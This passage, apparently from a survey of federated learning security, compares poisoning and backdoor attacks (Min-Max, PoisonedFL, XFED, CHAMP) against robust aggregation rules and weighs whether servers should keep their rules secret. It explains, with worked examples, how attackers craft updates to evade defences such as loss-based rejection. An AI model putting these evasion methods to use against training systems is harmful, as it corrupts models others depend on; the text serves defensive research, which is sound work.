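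The substitution is rough. Global changes can be smaller than the differences between clients, because averaging many clients removes much of their random variation, but early in training they may be larger. The formula also treats rises and falls differently. With a deviation of 0.025, a parameter that usually rises by 0.1 contributes 0.1 + 4 × 0.025 = 0.2, while one that usually falls by 0.1 contributes −0.1 + 4 × 0.025 = 0.

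Mouri and colleagues define an "update" as the client's new parameters, not the change it made to them. Taken literally, this definition means that X_uv shrinks every parameter slightly towards zero. Because the parameters change slowly, this push would keep nearly the same direction from round to round, which may account for some of the attack's strength.

The estimate goes wrong in the ten-client example. Suppose the parameter is positive and has risen by exactly 1.0 in every earlier round. The median change is 1.0 and the deviation is zero, so each malicious client subtracts 1.0 from its honest update and sends 0, which is far outside the honest range. The mean falls to 0.8, a larger shift than Min-Max achieves, while trimmed mean and the median again return 0.95. Krum excludes the malicious values and returns 1.0. The honest clients' updates are too close together here for the size of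 the global step to indicate a safe distance.

Two groups have tested MPAF and PoisonedFL on MNIST. The table gives the loss of accuracy in percentage points. The figures for Xie and colleagues are the error rate under attack minus the error rate without one.

| Server's rule | MPAF (Xie and colleagues) | PoisonedFL (Xie and colleagues) | MPAF (Mouri and colleagues) | PoisonedFL (Mouri and colleagues) | XFED, X_uv (Mouri and colleagues) |
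|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 87.9 | 87.9 | 84.9 | 83.6 | 81.4 |
| Median | 4.0 | 81.8 | 5.2 | 8.3 | 12.2 |
| Trimmed mean | 9.1 | 86.6 | 5.6 | 14.0 | 15.2 |
| Multi-Krum | 0.7 | 73.2 | 5.6 | 4.7 | 12.5 |
| FLAME | −0.1 | 85.7 | 3.4 | 3.6 | 79.2 |
| FLTrust | 0.0 | 85.2 | 5.0 | 7.2 | 7.4 |

The two groups agree about plain averaging and, roughly, about MPAF, but they disagree completely about PoisonedFL under every robust rule in the table. Their settings also differed. Xie and colleagues divided the data unevenly, selected a tenth of the clients in each round and trained for well over 2,000 rounds. Mouri and colleagues divided MNIST evenly and had every client take part in every round. At least one of their other experiments, on Fashion-MNIST, ran for only 250 rounds. PoisonedFL's effect builds up over time, so the length of training may explain much of the difference, but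 neither group isolates that factor.

On MNIST, XFED did far more damage against four recent defences than against the older rules. It lowered accuracy by 12 to 15 points against median, trimmed mean and Multi-Krum, not much more than Min-Max did. Against FLAME, Clipped-Clustering, SignGuard and FreqFed, it lowered accuracy by 79 to 81 points, which left the model close to guessing. Min-Max lowered accuracy by 24 to 35 points against those four.

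FLTrust was the exception on every dataset, with X_uv lowering accuracy by only 1.8 to 8.8 points. On Fashion-MNIST the drop was 1.8 points, compared with 6.3 for LIE and 8.3 for MPAF. XFED relies on the server comparing clients with one another, so that an update at an ordinary distance will pass. FLTrust evaluates updates by their direction instead, so choosing the distance well helps the attacker little.

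Mouri and colleagues object that FLTrust's clean dataset violates the principle that the server should hold no client data. The objection applies only if the data comes from clients. FLTrust's server collects its own data, which may be difficult in some applications but does not expose anyone's private data.

The same reasoning makes Xie and colleagues' result for PoisonedFL under FLTrust surprising. In a model with many parameters, a random direction is almost perpendicular to the server's update, so FLTrust should give it almost no weight. One possible explanation is that honest updates also become nearly perpendicular to the server's update late in training, when they consist mostly of noise. Because FLTrust divides by the total weight, even updates with tiny weights would then affect the average.

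### Adjusting to the response

PoisonedFL's test already uses the global model as feedback. Two other attacks make feedback their main substitute for knowing the rule.

Wei, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Covert Model Poisoning Against Federated Learning*, designed a "blind" attack meant to make the model give wrong labels chosen by the attacker, such as 8 for a handwritten 9. After each round, the attacker measures the distance between the malicious model it last sent and the global model the server returned. If the distance is below a threshold, the attacker concludes the attack got through and takes a larger step next time. Otherwise it takes a smaller one. The other malicious clients send the same model with a little noise added.

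An attacker who gets feedback still needs many malicious clients and enough variation among clients to hide the malicious updates. With 50 clients, 20% of them malicious, the model gave the attacker's labels 75.7% of the time after 300 rounds of Krum. This rate was 40.4% with 16% malicious clients and 11.6% with 12%. Under trimmed mean, with 20% malicious, it was 34.6% when the data was evenly divided and 70.2% when it was most uneven.

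The distance test works well with Krum, which uses one client's submission as the global model, so a successful attack brings the distance to zero. It is unreliable when the server averages updates. In the ten-client example, suppose the server takes the mean and the threshold is 0.05. If both malicious clients send 0.8, the mean is 0.96 and the distance is 0.16, so the attacker retreats, concluding that the server rejected the updates. Any value below about 0.94 leads to the same conclusion, although the server filters nothing. The test can also make the opposite error, because an almost honest update will be close to the global model whether or not the server used it.

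In CHAMP, the backdoor attack by McGaughey and colleagues, the attacker checks for the effect of its update instead of the update's position. The attacker splits its data into several sets, adds the backdoor to varying proportions of the examples in each, including zero, and trains a reference model on each set. It then trains a simple classifier to tell, from a model's outputs on images with the trigger, whether that model has learned the backdoor. In each round it applies the classifier to the new global model.

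The result is a score between 0 and 1. In the attacker's next round of training, a higher score puts more weight on the backdoor and less on resembling honest updates. McGaughey and colleagues report that attack success increased by an average of 47.07% across two datasets and nine robust rules.

This signal does not require the rule to select a whole update, so it applies to more rules than the distance test. But it measures whether the backdoor is present, so a backdoor that persists from earlier rounds could keep the score high after the server has begun to reject the attacker's updates. CHAMP works best when the model's behaviour changes quickly after each accepted update. A rule that admits a small, shortened part of every update would produce a slow response that is hard to attribute to any one round.

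Whether these attackers remain ignorant of the rule depends on what counts as knowledge. They meet the formal definition of AGR-agnostic for the same reason XFED does, and they never identify the server's rule. PoisonedFL adjusts only its scale, the blind attack only its step size, and CHAMP only the weight it gives to camouflage.

Feedback attackers start without knowing the rule, but during training they learn a small, useful part of it, namely how it responds to their own updates. An attacker who knows the rule can learn much the same thing by simulating it. If the server runs Krum, for example, that attacker can test seven values of γ on its own computer before sending anything. A feedback attacker gets at most one new observation per round, and the safe limit may have changed by the time it has several. PoisonedFL provides even less new information per round, because its consecutive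 50-round windows share 49 rounds.

Finding a safe size for malicious updates by trial and error assumes that the server doesn't penalize failed attempts. Adaptive federated averaging violates this assumption because it eventually blocks clients with a poor record. PoisonedFL starts with updates eight times as long as the last change to the global model and shrinks them only after they appear to have failed. A server that keeps such records could block the attacker's clients before the attacker found a safe size.

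## How much knowledge of the rule adds to an attack

An attacker who knows the aggregation rule should never do worse than one who doesn't, because they can ignore that knowledge and run an AGR-agnostic attack. In published experiments, the advantage of tailoring an attack to the rule ranges from nothing to about 80 percentage points of accuracy. But in roughly a quarter of Shejwalkar and Houmansadr's main comparisons, the tailored attack did less damage than an agnostic one.

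### Why knowledge should not hurt

Let D(*a*, *R*) be the damage that attack *a* does when the server runs rule *R*, and let *p*(*R*) be the probability that the server runs it. An attacker who knows the rule can choose the best attack for it. One who doesn't has to choose a single attack for all the rules the server might be running. The average advantage of knowing is therefore

value of knowing the rule = Σ *p*(*R*) · maxₐ D(*a*, *R*) − maxₐ Σ *p*(*R*) · D(*a*, *R*)

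Knowing the server's aggregation rule cannot reduce the damage an attacker can do, because the best attack against a given rule does at least as much damage under that rule as any other attack. The knowledge adds nothing if one attack is best against every rule the server might run.

The argument assumes that the attacker can find the best attack, that "best" means most damaging to the trained model, and that the server does not change its rule when it discovers that the attacker knows it. Published tailored attacks don't meet the first two conditions, because they search along a few fixed directions and mostly maximise the shift in a single round rather than the final loss of accuracy. Agnostic attacks are imperfect too, so the measured gap between the two kinds can be larger or smaller than the true value of knowing the rule, and can even be negative.

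### Tailored and agnostic attacks on the same systems

Shejwalkar and Houmansadr provide the most extensive comparison. They tested seven robust rules on five combinations of dataset and model, with 20% of clients malicious, and averaged each result over three runs. The table shows the attack impact, in percentage points, on CIFAR-10 with AlexNet when the attacker sees all honest updates. The best agnostic attack is the strongest of LIE, Min-Max and Min-Sum.

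| Server's rule | Accuracy without attack (%) | Tailored attack | Best agnostic attack | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Krum | 53.5 | 43.6 | 30.1 (Min-Sum) | 13.5 |
| Multi-Krum | 67.6 | 36.8 | 30.8 (Min-Sum) | 6.0 |
| Bulyan | 66.9 | 45.6 | 44.5 (Min-Sum) | 1.1 |
| Trimmed mean | 67.7 | 45.8 | 41.6 (Min-Max) | 4.2 |
| Median | 65.5 | 40.9 | 39.6 (Min-Sum) | 1.3 |
| Adaptive federated averaging (AFA) | 66.8 | 47.0 | 31.5 (Min-Max) | 15.5 |
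| Loss-based rejection | 66.8 | 56.3 | 42.9 (Min-Max) | 13.4 |

The gap column understates the value of knowing the rule, because it compares the tailored attack with whichever agnostic attack turned out best against each rule. Across the seven rules, the tailored attacks average 45.1 points and the best agnostic attacks 37.3. An attacker who used Min-Max every time would average 33.1, which widens the gap from 7.9 points to 12.1. On MNIST under Krum, Min-Max lowers accuracy by only 0.1 points, while Min-Sum lowers it by 28.5. An attacker who knew the rule's name but could not simulate it could still use the name to choose between the two attacks.

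Some gaps between tailored and AGR-agnostic attacks are small because the model has almost no accuracy left to lose. On the Purchase dataset under Krum, the tailored attack lowered accuracy by 61.3 points and Min-Max by 60.6, from a starting accuracy of 62.1%. Both attacks reduced the model to guessing among 100 classes, so the experiment cannot show which was stronger.

In a cross-device version of the CIFAR-10 test, the server selected 10 of the 50 clients in each round. The tailored attack on AFA still lowered accuracy by 41.4 points, compared with 3.8 for the best agnostic attack. Under the median, both kinds of attack lowered it by 20.3 points. The gap under AFA may be large because AFA compares the directions of updates and ignores their length, so Min-Max keeps within a distance limit that AFA does not impose. This can't be the whole explanation, because the tailored attack on AFA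 lowered accuracy by at most 3.4 points on MNIST and Purchase in the main experiments.

The paper's text and tables give different figures in several places. For the agnostic attack on Multi-Krum with FEMNIST, the text gives an impact of 55.3 points and the table gives 79.5. The introduction also reports an impact of 44.5 points on CIFAR-10 for an agnostic attacker who cannot see the honest updates, but the table lists 44.5 for an attacker who can see them and 41.1 for one who cannot. The tables are the better source because they list every setting separately.

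### When the agnostic attack does better

An agnostic attack beat the tailored one in 6 of the 35 combinations of rule, dataset and model when the attacker saw the honest updates, and in 13 when the attacker had to estimate them. Agnostic attacks had their largest advantage against Multi-Krum on FEMNIST, where Min-Max lowered accuracy by 79.5 points and the tailored attack by 57.1.

The tailored attack on Multi-Krum lowered accuracy by 78.8 points when the attacker saw the honest updates, but by more than 20 points less when the attacker had to estimate them. Min-Max did no worse with estimates. Each FEMNIST client holds one person's handwriting, and the attacker controls only about 12 of the 60 clients in a round. Simulating Multi-Krum on so few, unusual updates may be a poor guide to what the real server will accept. An attacker who knew this could run Min-Max instead, so the true value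 of knowing the rule here is at least zero, not minus 22.4 points.

Some of the other reversals may be due to chance. For trimmed mean on Purchase, when the attacker could not see the honest updates, the tailored attack lowered accuracy by 22.2 points and Min-Max lowered it by 26.8. But Min-Max lowered it by only 16.9 points when the attacker could see them, and an attack should not become ten points stronger with less information. Shejwalkar and Houmansadr attribute a similar anomaly of 3.9 points to randomness, because each result comes from fresh training runs with new starting parameters and a new division of the data. The reversal for trimmed mean on FEMNIST is more convincing because it appears in both settings. The tailored attack lowered accuracy by 24.3 points and the agnostic attack by 29.7 when the attacker saw the updates, and by 20.1 and 25.2 points when it did not.

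These results confirm that the published tailored attacks are not optimal, and the quality of an attack can matter more than knowledge of the rule. In these experiments, Min-Max or Min-Sum beat Fang and colleagues' attack, which assumes the attacker knows the rule, in 66 of 70 comparisons. Under trimmed mean on CIFAR-10, for example, Min-Max lowered accuracy by 41.6 points, compared with 15.8 for Fang and colleagues' attack. Shejwalkar and Houmansadr may have weakened that attack on Krum by starting it from the honest average. Even so, comparing an old tailored attack with a new agnostic one is a poor way to measure the value of knowing the rule.

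### How very large updates defeat loss-based rejection

The largest gaps are for a defence that Fang and colleagues proposed against their own attacks. For each client, the server uses a robust rule to compute the global model twice, once with the client's update and once without it. It then compares the two models on a small validation dataset. If *f* clients may be malicious, the server rejects the *f* updates that most increase the loss (a measure of how wrong the model's predictions are) or the error rate. A combined version rejects any update that fails either test.

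Loss-based rejection initially looked promising as a defence. With logistic regression on MNIST, Fang and colleagues' attack on trimmed mean raised the error rate from 12% to 23%, and adding loss-based rejection brought it back to 12%.

Shejwalkar and Houmansadr tested the combined version, with trimmed mean as the robust rule, and defeated it with a very simple attack in which the malicious clients add an arbitrarily large vector to the average honest update. On MNIST, this attack lowered accuracy by 84.2 points, to about 12%, while the strongest agnostic attack lowered it by 23.4 points. On Purchase, the drops were 89.2 and 18.9 points.

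The attack works because the robust rule used for scoring is good at ignoring extreme values. If it excludes every huge malicious update, leaving one out barely changes the result. Leaving out an honest update also changes little, so all clients get similar scores. The server can't use these scores to decide which updates to reject, and it accepts some of the huge ones.

In the ten-client example, suppose the two malicious clients each send −1,000,000, the server scores updates using a trimmed mean that removes two values at each end, and the loss is lowest when the parameter moves by 1.0, the honest average. With all ten updates, the trimmed mean is 0.95. Leaving out either malicious value or the honest 0.8 raises it to 0.98, while leaving out any other honest value gives between 0.92 and 0.96. Three updates therefore tie as the most harmful, and the server has to reject two of them. If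 it chooses at random, two times out of three the server keeps a malicious value, and the average of the remaining eight updates is then about −125,000.

Under Min-Max, both malicious clients would send 0.8. The server would then reject two of the three values of 0.8, and the remaining eight would average exactly 1.0. Knowing the rule is so valuable here because the attacker can then see that staying close to the honest updates is a mistake. The attack itself needs no simulation, and on MNIST it worked equally well whether or not the attacker saw the honest updates.

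The attack appears to depend on the server averaging the surviving updates. Fang and colleagues instead describe using a robust rule, such as trimmed mean, to combine them. In the example, if trimmed mean again removed two values at each end, it would discard the remaining −1,000,000 from the eight survivors and return 1.0. The 84.2-point loss is therefore strong evidence against rejection followed by averaging, but not against the defence as first proposed.

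### The cost of guessing the wrong rule

An attacker who doesn't know the aggregation rule can build an attack against a surrogate rule. Fang and colleagues tested this using logistic regression on MNIST, with the attacker estimating the honest clients' updates. The table shows the error rates.

| Attack | Server runs Krum | Server runs trimmed mean | Server runs the median |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14% | 12% | 13% |
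| Built for Krum | 70% | 15% | 18% |
| Built for trimmed mean | 14% | 25% | 20% |

The attack built for Krum added 56 points to the error rate under Krum but only 3 under trimmed mean. The attack built for trimmed mean had no effect on Krum, probably because it places every parameter near or beyond the edge of the honest range, which puts the whole update far from the honest ones. Fang and colleagues also report that this attack transfers well to the median, but they use the same attack for both rules, so this is not a case of an attacker guessing the wrong rule.

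These figures give a rough estimate of how much knowing the rule adds. Suppose the server is equally likely to run Krum or trimmed mean, and the attacker has only these two attacks. An attacker who knows the rule adds 56 points against Krum or 13 against trimmed mean, an average of 34.5. One who always uses the Krum attack averages 29.5, so knowing the rule adds 5 points on average. Always using the trimmed-mean attack would average only 6.5. The Krum attack is the better guess unless the server has less than about a 15% chance of running Krum.

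An attack designed for the wrong rule loses less of its effect when that rule is related to the real one. The attack on Krum raised Bulyan's error rate from 14% to 36%, because Bulyan begins by running Krum repeatedly. An attack can even lose none of its effect if the real rule is weaker than the one the attacker assumed. In a smaller test on 6,000 MNIST images, the trimmed-mean attack raised the error rate from 12% to 27% under trimmed mean and from 10% to 54% under plain averaging.

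An attacker can also guess the rule correctly but miss another part of the defence. When the server combined trimmed mean with loss-based rejection, the attack built for trimmed mean had no effect, while the one built for Krum raised the error rate from 12% to 18%.

### The rule or the honest updates

Seeing the honest clients' updates can help an attacker more than knowing the aggregation rule. When Fang and colleagues tested trimmed mean with logistic regression, an attacker who knew the rule but had to estimate those updates raised the error rate from 12% to 23%. An attacker who knew the rule and also saw the updates raised it to 52%.

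The attacker needs the honest updates partly to work out which way each parameter is moving. In a related test with a neural network, an attacker who estimated the direction from 20 of 100 clients was right for 76% of the parameters. It would have pushed the other 24% in the correct direction, helping the model. On the neural networks, though, seeing the honest updates added less error, between zero and nine points under trimmed mean.

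The table uses Shejwalkar and Houmansadr's results to compare attack impact, in percentage points, when the attacker knows the rule and when it does not. The first case uses the tailored attack, and the second uses the better of Min-Max and Min-Sum. The CIFAR-10 results are for AlexNet, and DnC is Shejwalkar and Houmansadr's own defence.

| Rule and dataset | Knows neither | Sees honest updates only | Knows rule only | Both |
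|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median, CIFAR-10 | 39.5 | 39.6 | 39.1 | 40.9 |
| AFA, CIFAR-10 | 22.2 | 31.5 | 46.8 | 47.0 |
| Krum, FEMNIST | 8.0 | 9.8 | 2.9 | 30.0 |
| DnC, FEMNIST | 11.7 | 79.3 | 10.2 | 78.6 |

Knowing the rule or the other updates makes little difference under the median. Under AFA, knowing the rule is almost enough on its own. Under Krum, the attacker needs both, because knowing how Krum selects an update is of little use without knowing the other updates. Shejwalkar and Houmansadr explain that Krum adopts a single update, so an attacker with exact information can adjust its own update until Krum selects it. The other rules combine many updates, including honest ones that limit the damage.

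Seeing the honest updates strengthens an attack on DnC by nearly 70 points on FEMNIST, while knowing the rule adds nothing. The honest updates come from different people's handwriting and vary so much that an attacker who knows how widely they vary can craft malicious updates that DnC can't distinguish from them.

### Newer defences

Yang and colleagues compared tailored and agnostic backdoor attacks on FLAME, which shortens long updates and filters out those with unusual directions. They measured how often the trigger produced the attacker's chosen label. Averaged over three image datasets and four shares of malicious clients, the tailored attack's success rate was about 6 percentage points higher when the attacker could see the honest updates, and about 13 points higher when it could not. The largest gap was on CIFAR-10 with 10% malicious clients and no access to the honest updates, where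 the tailored attack succeeded 79% of the time and the agnostic attack 54%.

Results against MDAM, which averages the most tightly grouped set of clients, depend more on how many clients the attacker controls. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images, neither attack worked with 10% malicious clients. With 20%, when the attacker saw the honest updates and clients sent momentum, the tailored attack succeeded 99% of the time and the agnostic one 61%. Without momentum, the agnostic attack did slightly better, at 98% compared with 95% for the tailored attack. Both attacks use similar distance tests, which may explain why knowing the rule has no consistent effect.

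With 20% malicious clients, Yang and colleagues' agnostic attack against FLDetector succeeded 100% of the time on Fashion-MNIST, 84% on CIFAR-10 and 73% on FEMNIST. They do not present a tailored attack, but one could add at most 0, 16 and 27 percentage points, respectively.

Their attack on Centered Clipping is the clearest example of poor tailoring, because guessing too high a threshold can do more damage than knowing the true one, as in the clothing-image test described earlier. On CIFAR-10, with 2% malicious clients and a true threshold of 10, the attack reduced accuracy from 66% to 64% when the attacker knew the threshold, and to 10% when the attacker guessed 100. The exact size of this difference is doubtful, because the same guess did less damage with 5% malicious clients, leaving accuracy at 32%.

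*EnCAgg* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a more recent defence, describes a server that already knows a few clients to be honest. The server reduces the updates to the two directions in which they vary most, groups updates that lie close together, and uses the known clients to identify the honest group. On MNIST with 10% malicious clients, LIE and Min-Max each lowered accuracy by about 0.4 percentage points, from 98.6%. With 60% malicious clients, each lowered it by less than one percentage point.

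A tailored attack on EnCAgg hides its harmful component in the directions that the server ignores when grouping. It lowered accuracy by 1.1 points with 10% malicious clients and 3.9 points with 60%, assuming that this test also used MNIST, as the accuracies suggest. Knowing the rule therefore made the damage several times larger, though still small. The attacker cannot make the hidden component very large, because its direction would then become one of the two with the greatest variation, which the server uses for grouping.

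The advantage can also grow with the size of the model. *A Practical and Secure Byzantine Robust Aggregator* (2025) discusses practical implementations of a class of strongly robust rules that withstand many existing attacks. HIDRA, an attack designed for those implementations, shifts their output in proportion to the square root of the number of parameters, so the shift would be ten times as large for a model with a hundred times as many parameters.

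### Why the gap depends on the rule

The ten-client example avoids most of the complications in these experiments because the attacker sees every honest value and only one round matters. The table shows how far two malicious clients can move the output from its honest value of 1.0. In the Min-Max attack, both clients send 0.8. The third-column figures for Krum and Multi-Krum are the best found for an attacker who knows the rule, not proven limits.

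| Server's rule | Shift under Min-Max | Shift when the attacker knows the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Trimmed mean (two removed at each end) | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Median | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Multi-Krum (eight averaged) | about 0.09 | about 0.09 |
| Krum | 0.10 | 0.115 |
| Loss-based rejection, then averaging | 0 | no limit |
| Mean | 0.04 | no limit |

How much an attacker gains from knowing the rule depends on how the rule treats an update more extreme than the one a cautious attacker would send. The trimmed mean and the median are unaffected by the excess, and Krum and Multi-Krum soon exclude the update, so the attacker gains little or nothing by going further. The mean keeps shifting as the update gets more extreme, so a cautious attacker does much less damage than one who knows the rule.

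Knowing the rule gives an attacker some advantage against trimmed mean when the model has many parameters. Min-Max limits a malicious update's total distance from the honest updates, so the update cannot reach the edge of the honest range in every parameter at once. Suppose 10 of 50 clients are malicious and the honest values of each parameter follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Min-Max can then move each parameter of the malicious update by about 1σ, which shifts the trimmed mean by about 0.31σ. An attacker who knows the rule can exceed every honest value in every parameter and shift the trimmed mean by about 0.42σ, roughly a third more. Making the malicious values more extreme does not increase this shift.

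When the server averages updates, an attacker can shift the result by any amount, but the model's accuracy cannot fall much below that of guessing. How much damage a cautious attack forgoes depends on the task. When Zhang and colleagues let up to 10% of clients attack in any round, LIE and Min-Max lowered accuracy under plain averaging by about 2 points on MNIST, but by 45 and 39 points on CIFAR-10. An attacker who knew that the server was averaging could have reduced either model to guessing by sending very large updates.

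## Whether the rule should be assumed secret

If an aggregation rule is much weaker against attackers who know it, its operator has an obvious reason to hide it. Security engineers usually advise against depending on such secrets. This advice comes from Kerckhoffs's principle, a nineteenth-century maxim of cryptography that a system should stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key.

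### Kerckhoffs's principle

Auguste Kerckhoffs's *La cryptographie militaire* (1883) lists six requirements for a military field cipher. One is that the cipher should not need secrecy and could fall into enemy hands without harm. Another is that correspondents could remember the key without written notes and change it at will. By "secrecy" Kerckhoffs meant hiding the system's tables, code dictionaries and machines, not the key. Petitcolas gives the modern version in *Kerckhoffs’ Principle*, which says that security must come from the choice of keys alone and that designers should treat everything else, including the algorithm, as public knowledge.

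Kerckhoffs argued that a secret shared by too many people gets out, even if all of them are loyal, because any battle may expose it. During Napoleon's war in Spain, a Spaniard stole the French marshal Suchet's cipher and used it to help his countrymen retake two towns. Army commanders also cannot change their conventions whenever they like, so a stolen system may stay in use for some time.

A weak system can also fail without its users noticing. Kerckhoffs tells of a coded telegram that reached the French war ministry while the official who held the key was away. The minister asked a staff officer to try reading it without the key, and the officer succeeded within hours. The ministry learned only by accident that its cipher was weak. Kerckhoffs wanted military schools to teach ciphers openly, partly because officers who had learned to break them would make fewer mistakes when using them.

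He limited the argument to systems that many commanders would use for an unlimited time. He thought many ingenious schemes would be adequate for a brief exchange between a few people.

Machine-learning security has a similar convention. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, defines a white-box attack as one in which the attacker has full knowledge of the system, including any defences. It acknowledges that this is a very strong assumption, made mainly to test systems against worst-case attackers and to evaluate defences. The wider belief that openness improves security is harder to trace to evidence. *The Pitfalls of “Security by Obscurity”* (2025) reports that much of it lies in "folklore and institutional memory", with few written records. Whether the belief applies to aggregation rules therefore depends on how closely they resemble military ciphers.

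### Aggregation rules compared with ciphers

An aggregation rule is easier to keep secret than an army's cipher. Every officer who sends or receives a message needs the cipher, but a federated client can train and send its update without knowing the rule. Only the provider's staff and contractors need access to it. In that respect the rule is closer to Kerckhoffs's brief exchange between a few people. The difference from an army's cipher is smaller in cross-silo systems, where banks or hospitals may insist on knowing how the server combines their updates before they take part. Each partner then knows the rule, and an attacker could learn it by breaking into any of them.

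Attackers may not need a leak if they can guess or imitate the system. NIST describes researchers who trained a substitute for Proofpoint's email filter, then used what they learned from it to evade the real one. Guessing an aggregation rule may be even easier, because the best-known rules are published and an attacker can test an attack against each of them privately.

The provider can easily replace a rule by changing the software on its own server, without updating the phones. But it has few good rules to choose from and has to test each on the task at hand, since some slow learning or cope badly with uneven data. A new rule also does not repair a model that the attacker has already damaged. The provider would have to go back to a version from before the attack, which it could identify only if it knew when the attack began.

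An operator may not know that an attacker has learned its aggregation rule. A sudden collapse in accuracy is easy to notice, but a loss of a few points could have many causes, and a backdoor leaves ordinary accuracy almost unchanged. Even an operator who notices the damage cannot easily tell whether the attacker knew the rule or got lucky with an AGR-agnostic attack.

Kerckhoffs's argument also depends on having a public system good enough to replace the secret one. He accepted that a cipher meeting his requirements could not be mathematically unbreakable, but maintained that it could be unbreakable in practice. No known aggregation rule offers protection that strong. Robustness proofs hold even when the rule is public, but they only limit the damage, and the limits can be loose.

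A public rule can still be better than a secret one. In the MNIST tests by Shejwalkar and Houmansadr, the strongest agnostic attack lowered accuracy by 23.4 points under loss-based rejection, while their attack tailored to the median lowered it by only 4.4 points. Of these two rules, the median would be the better choice even if attackers knew about it and loss-based rejection stayed secret.

### The case for secrecy

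Shejwalkar and Houmansadr treat attackers who do not know the aggregation rule as an important practical case, because platforms can hide the rule's details to protect their proprietary models. NIST likewise calls black-box attacks, in which the attacker knows little or nothing about the system, the most practical kind. A provider that publishes its rule reveals it even to would-be attackers who would otherwise never have learned it.

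Evidence about real attackers is thin, but some of it suggests that they use simple methods. NIST cites a study of a commercial phishing-page detector whose operators send uncertain cases to human analysts. Among 4,600 such cases, the researchers found 100 that attackers had altered to fool the detector, by cropping, masking or blurring images rather than using the optimisation methods common in research. Attackers like these would probably not simulate Krum. However, the sample contained only uncertain cases, so it would have missed more sophisticated attacks that caused the detector to misclassify a page with high confidence.

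Secrecy might also help an operator who chooses between rules at random and hides the choice. The earlier results from Fang and colleagues for logistic regression on MNIST allow a rough calculation. The attacker has two attacks, one built for Krum and one for trimmed mean, and knows the probability of each rule but not which one the server has drawn. The attacker picks whichever attack does more damage on average. Suppose the server draws Krum with probability *p* and trimmed mean otherwise. The average error rates, in per cent, are then

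attack built for Krum: 70*p* + 15(1 − *p*)

attack built for trimmed mean: 14*p* + 25(1 − *p*)

The two are equal when *p* is about 0.15, which gives the server its lowest guaranteed error rate, 23.3%. The table compares this with other choices.

| The server's choice | Highest average error rate the attacker can cause |
|---|---|
| Krum, publicly | 70% |
| Trimmed mean, publicly | 25% |
| Median, publicly | 20% |
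| Secret draw: Krum 15%, trimmed mean 85% | 23.3% |
| Secret draw: Krum 3%, median 97% | 19.8% |

Secretly drawing at random between Krum and trimmed mean does 1.7 points better than using trimmed mean publicly, but using the median publicly does better still. The best secret draw beats the public median by only 0.2 points. The calculation covers one small experiment with two attacks and assumes a single draw for all of training. Still, it shows that choosing a good rule can matter much more than hiding which rule is in use.

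### What outsiders can learn about deployed systems

Fang and colleagues point out that a provider may publish its aggregation rule to make its system more transparent and earn users' trust. Users have some reason to want this transparency, because federated learning promises to protect their data and they cannot see what happens on the server.

Much of the software is already public. Flower, a popular open-source framework for federated learning, implements Krum, the median and trimmed mean alongside federated averaging. An attacker can download the code and learn exactly how each implementation breaks ties or sets its defaults. But the attacker cannot tell from the code which rule a particular company runs, with what parameters, or whether the company has added its own filters.

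A provider's privacy measures can narrow down which aggregation rules it might be using. Secure aggregation is a cryptographic method that lets the server learn the sum of the clients' updates without seeing any single update. From the sum, the server can calculate the mean, but it cannot sort individual values for the median or measure distances between updates for Krum. It can use norm clipping if the clients clip their own updates, but it then needs some proof that malicious clients have done so. Special protocols can compute more complex rules on hidden updates, but they require more computation and communication. So if a company announces that it uses ordinary secure aggregation, an outsider can rule out most robust rules. This helps an attacker, because knowing the rule is most useful when the rule is the mean.

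Publishing server code for outside inspection reveals more. In Google's confidential federated computations, devices encrypt their data so that only approved programs running in protected hardware can read it. Google publishes the code of those programs so that outsiders can check what they do. A provider that ran its aggregation rule in such a system could hardly hide the rule. It might still keep some settings, random draws or test data private, depending on what it had promised to make verifiable.

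Outsiders know a good deal about which aggregation rules some providers could be using, but much less about which rules most providers use. An attacker without inside access may never learn the exact rule, but researchers cannot safely assume that no attacker will, especially since some can infer part of the rule's behaviour from the global model.

### Whether part of the rule can serve as a key

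Kerckhoffs's principle allows one secret, so an operator might publish the algorithm and keep only a small, replaceable part of it private. A secret key protects a cipher because an attacker who knows everything else can do little better than try keys one by one. A 128-bit key has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible values, while a secret choice among six aggregation rules has only six, and one attack may work against several of them.

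Random subsampling of the model's parameters, as in DnC, provides many more possibilities. The server can draw a new selection every round and never has to send it to anyone. It therefore avoids the problem Kerckhoffs saw with the keys of his day. He called the ability to change them at will a "deceptive advantage" because armies could not count on doing so during a long campaign.

Even so, an attacker can do a lot without knowing the selection. If a malicious update differs from the honest ones in every parameter, almost any selection will reveal roughly the same pattern, so the attacker can practise on selections of its own. If the update differs in only a few parameters, the server's selection may miss them all. For example, in a model with a million parameters, an update might equal the honest average except for enormous changes to 100 of them. A selection of 10,000 parameters misses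 all 100 with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. The filter then detects nothing unusual, and the server includes those changes in its average.

If the server makes a new selection each round, an attacker who keeps trying has about a 99% chance of getting through at least once in ten rounds. To reduce this risk, the server can check several selections per round and keep only updates that pass every check. With five selections, the attacker's chance of passing all the checks in one round falls to about 0.7%. The server could also limit the length of updates, which would make a single success less harmful.

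The same problem affects any defence that redraws its secret. If an attack gets through with probability *q* in each round, the chance that it succeeds at least once in *T* rounds is 1 − (1 − *q*)ᵀ. For *q* = 5% and 50 rounds, this is about 92%. A secret drawn once and kept throughout training would let the same attack through only 5% of the time, if the attacker could not discover it. Redrawing therefore helps an attacker who needs only one success, for example with an enormous update that the server cannot undo. It is more useful to the defender against attacks that have to shift the model slightly in the same direction for many rounds.

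Switching between rules at random is especially dangerous if any of them is weak. Suppose the server in the ten-client example draws one of five rules in each round: trimmed mean, the median, Krum, Multi-Krum or the mean. Two malicious clients who always send −1,000,000 achieve little under the first four, but the server has about a 99% chance of drawing the mean at least once in 20 rounds. When it does, the output falls to about −200,000. If the server dropped the mean, keeping the draw secret would protect it very little. Attackers who don't know the draw could each send 0.8 and shift the output by 0.0725 on average, compared with 0.076 for attackers who know each draw in advance and choose their values to suit it.

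Randomness also makes a defence harder to test. An attack may fail because the defence is sound or because of an unlucky draw, so an evaluator needs to repeat the attack many times to tell which.

### Choosing a rule by testing its result

The server can avoid a bad choice of rule by testing each rule's output before accepting it. Yue, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Advancing Hybrid Defense for Byzantine Attacks in Federated Learning*, propose a defence that does this. In every round, the server applies several aggregation rules to the same updates, measures each resulting model's loss or accuracy on a small validation dataset, and keeps the best model.

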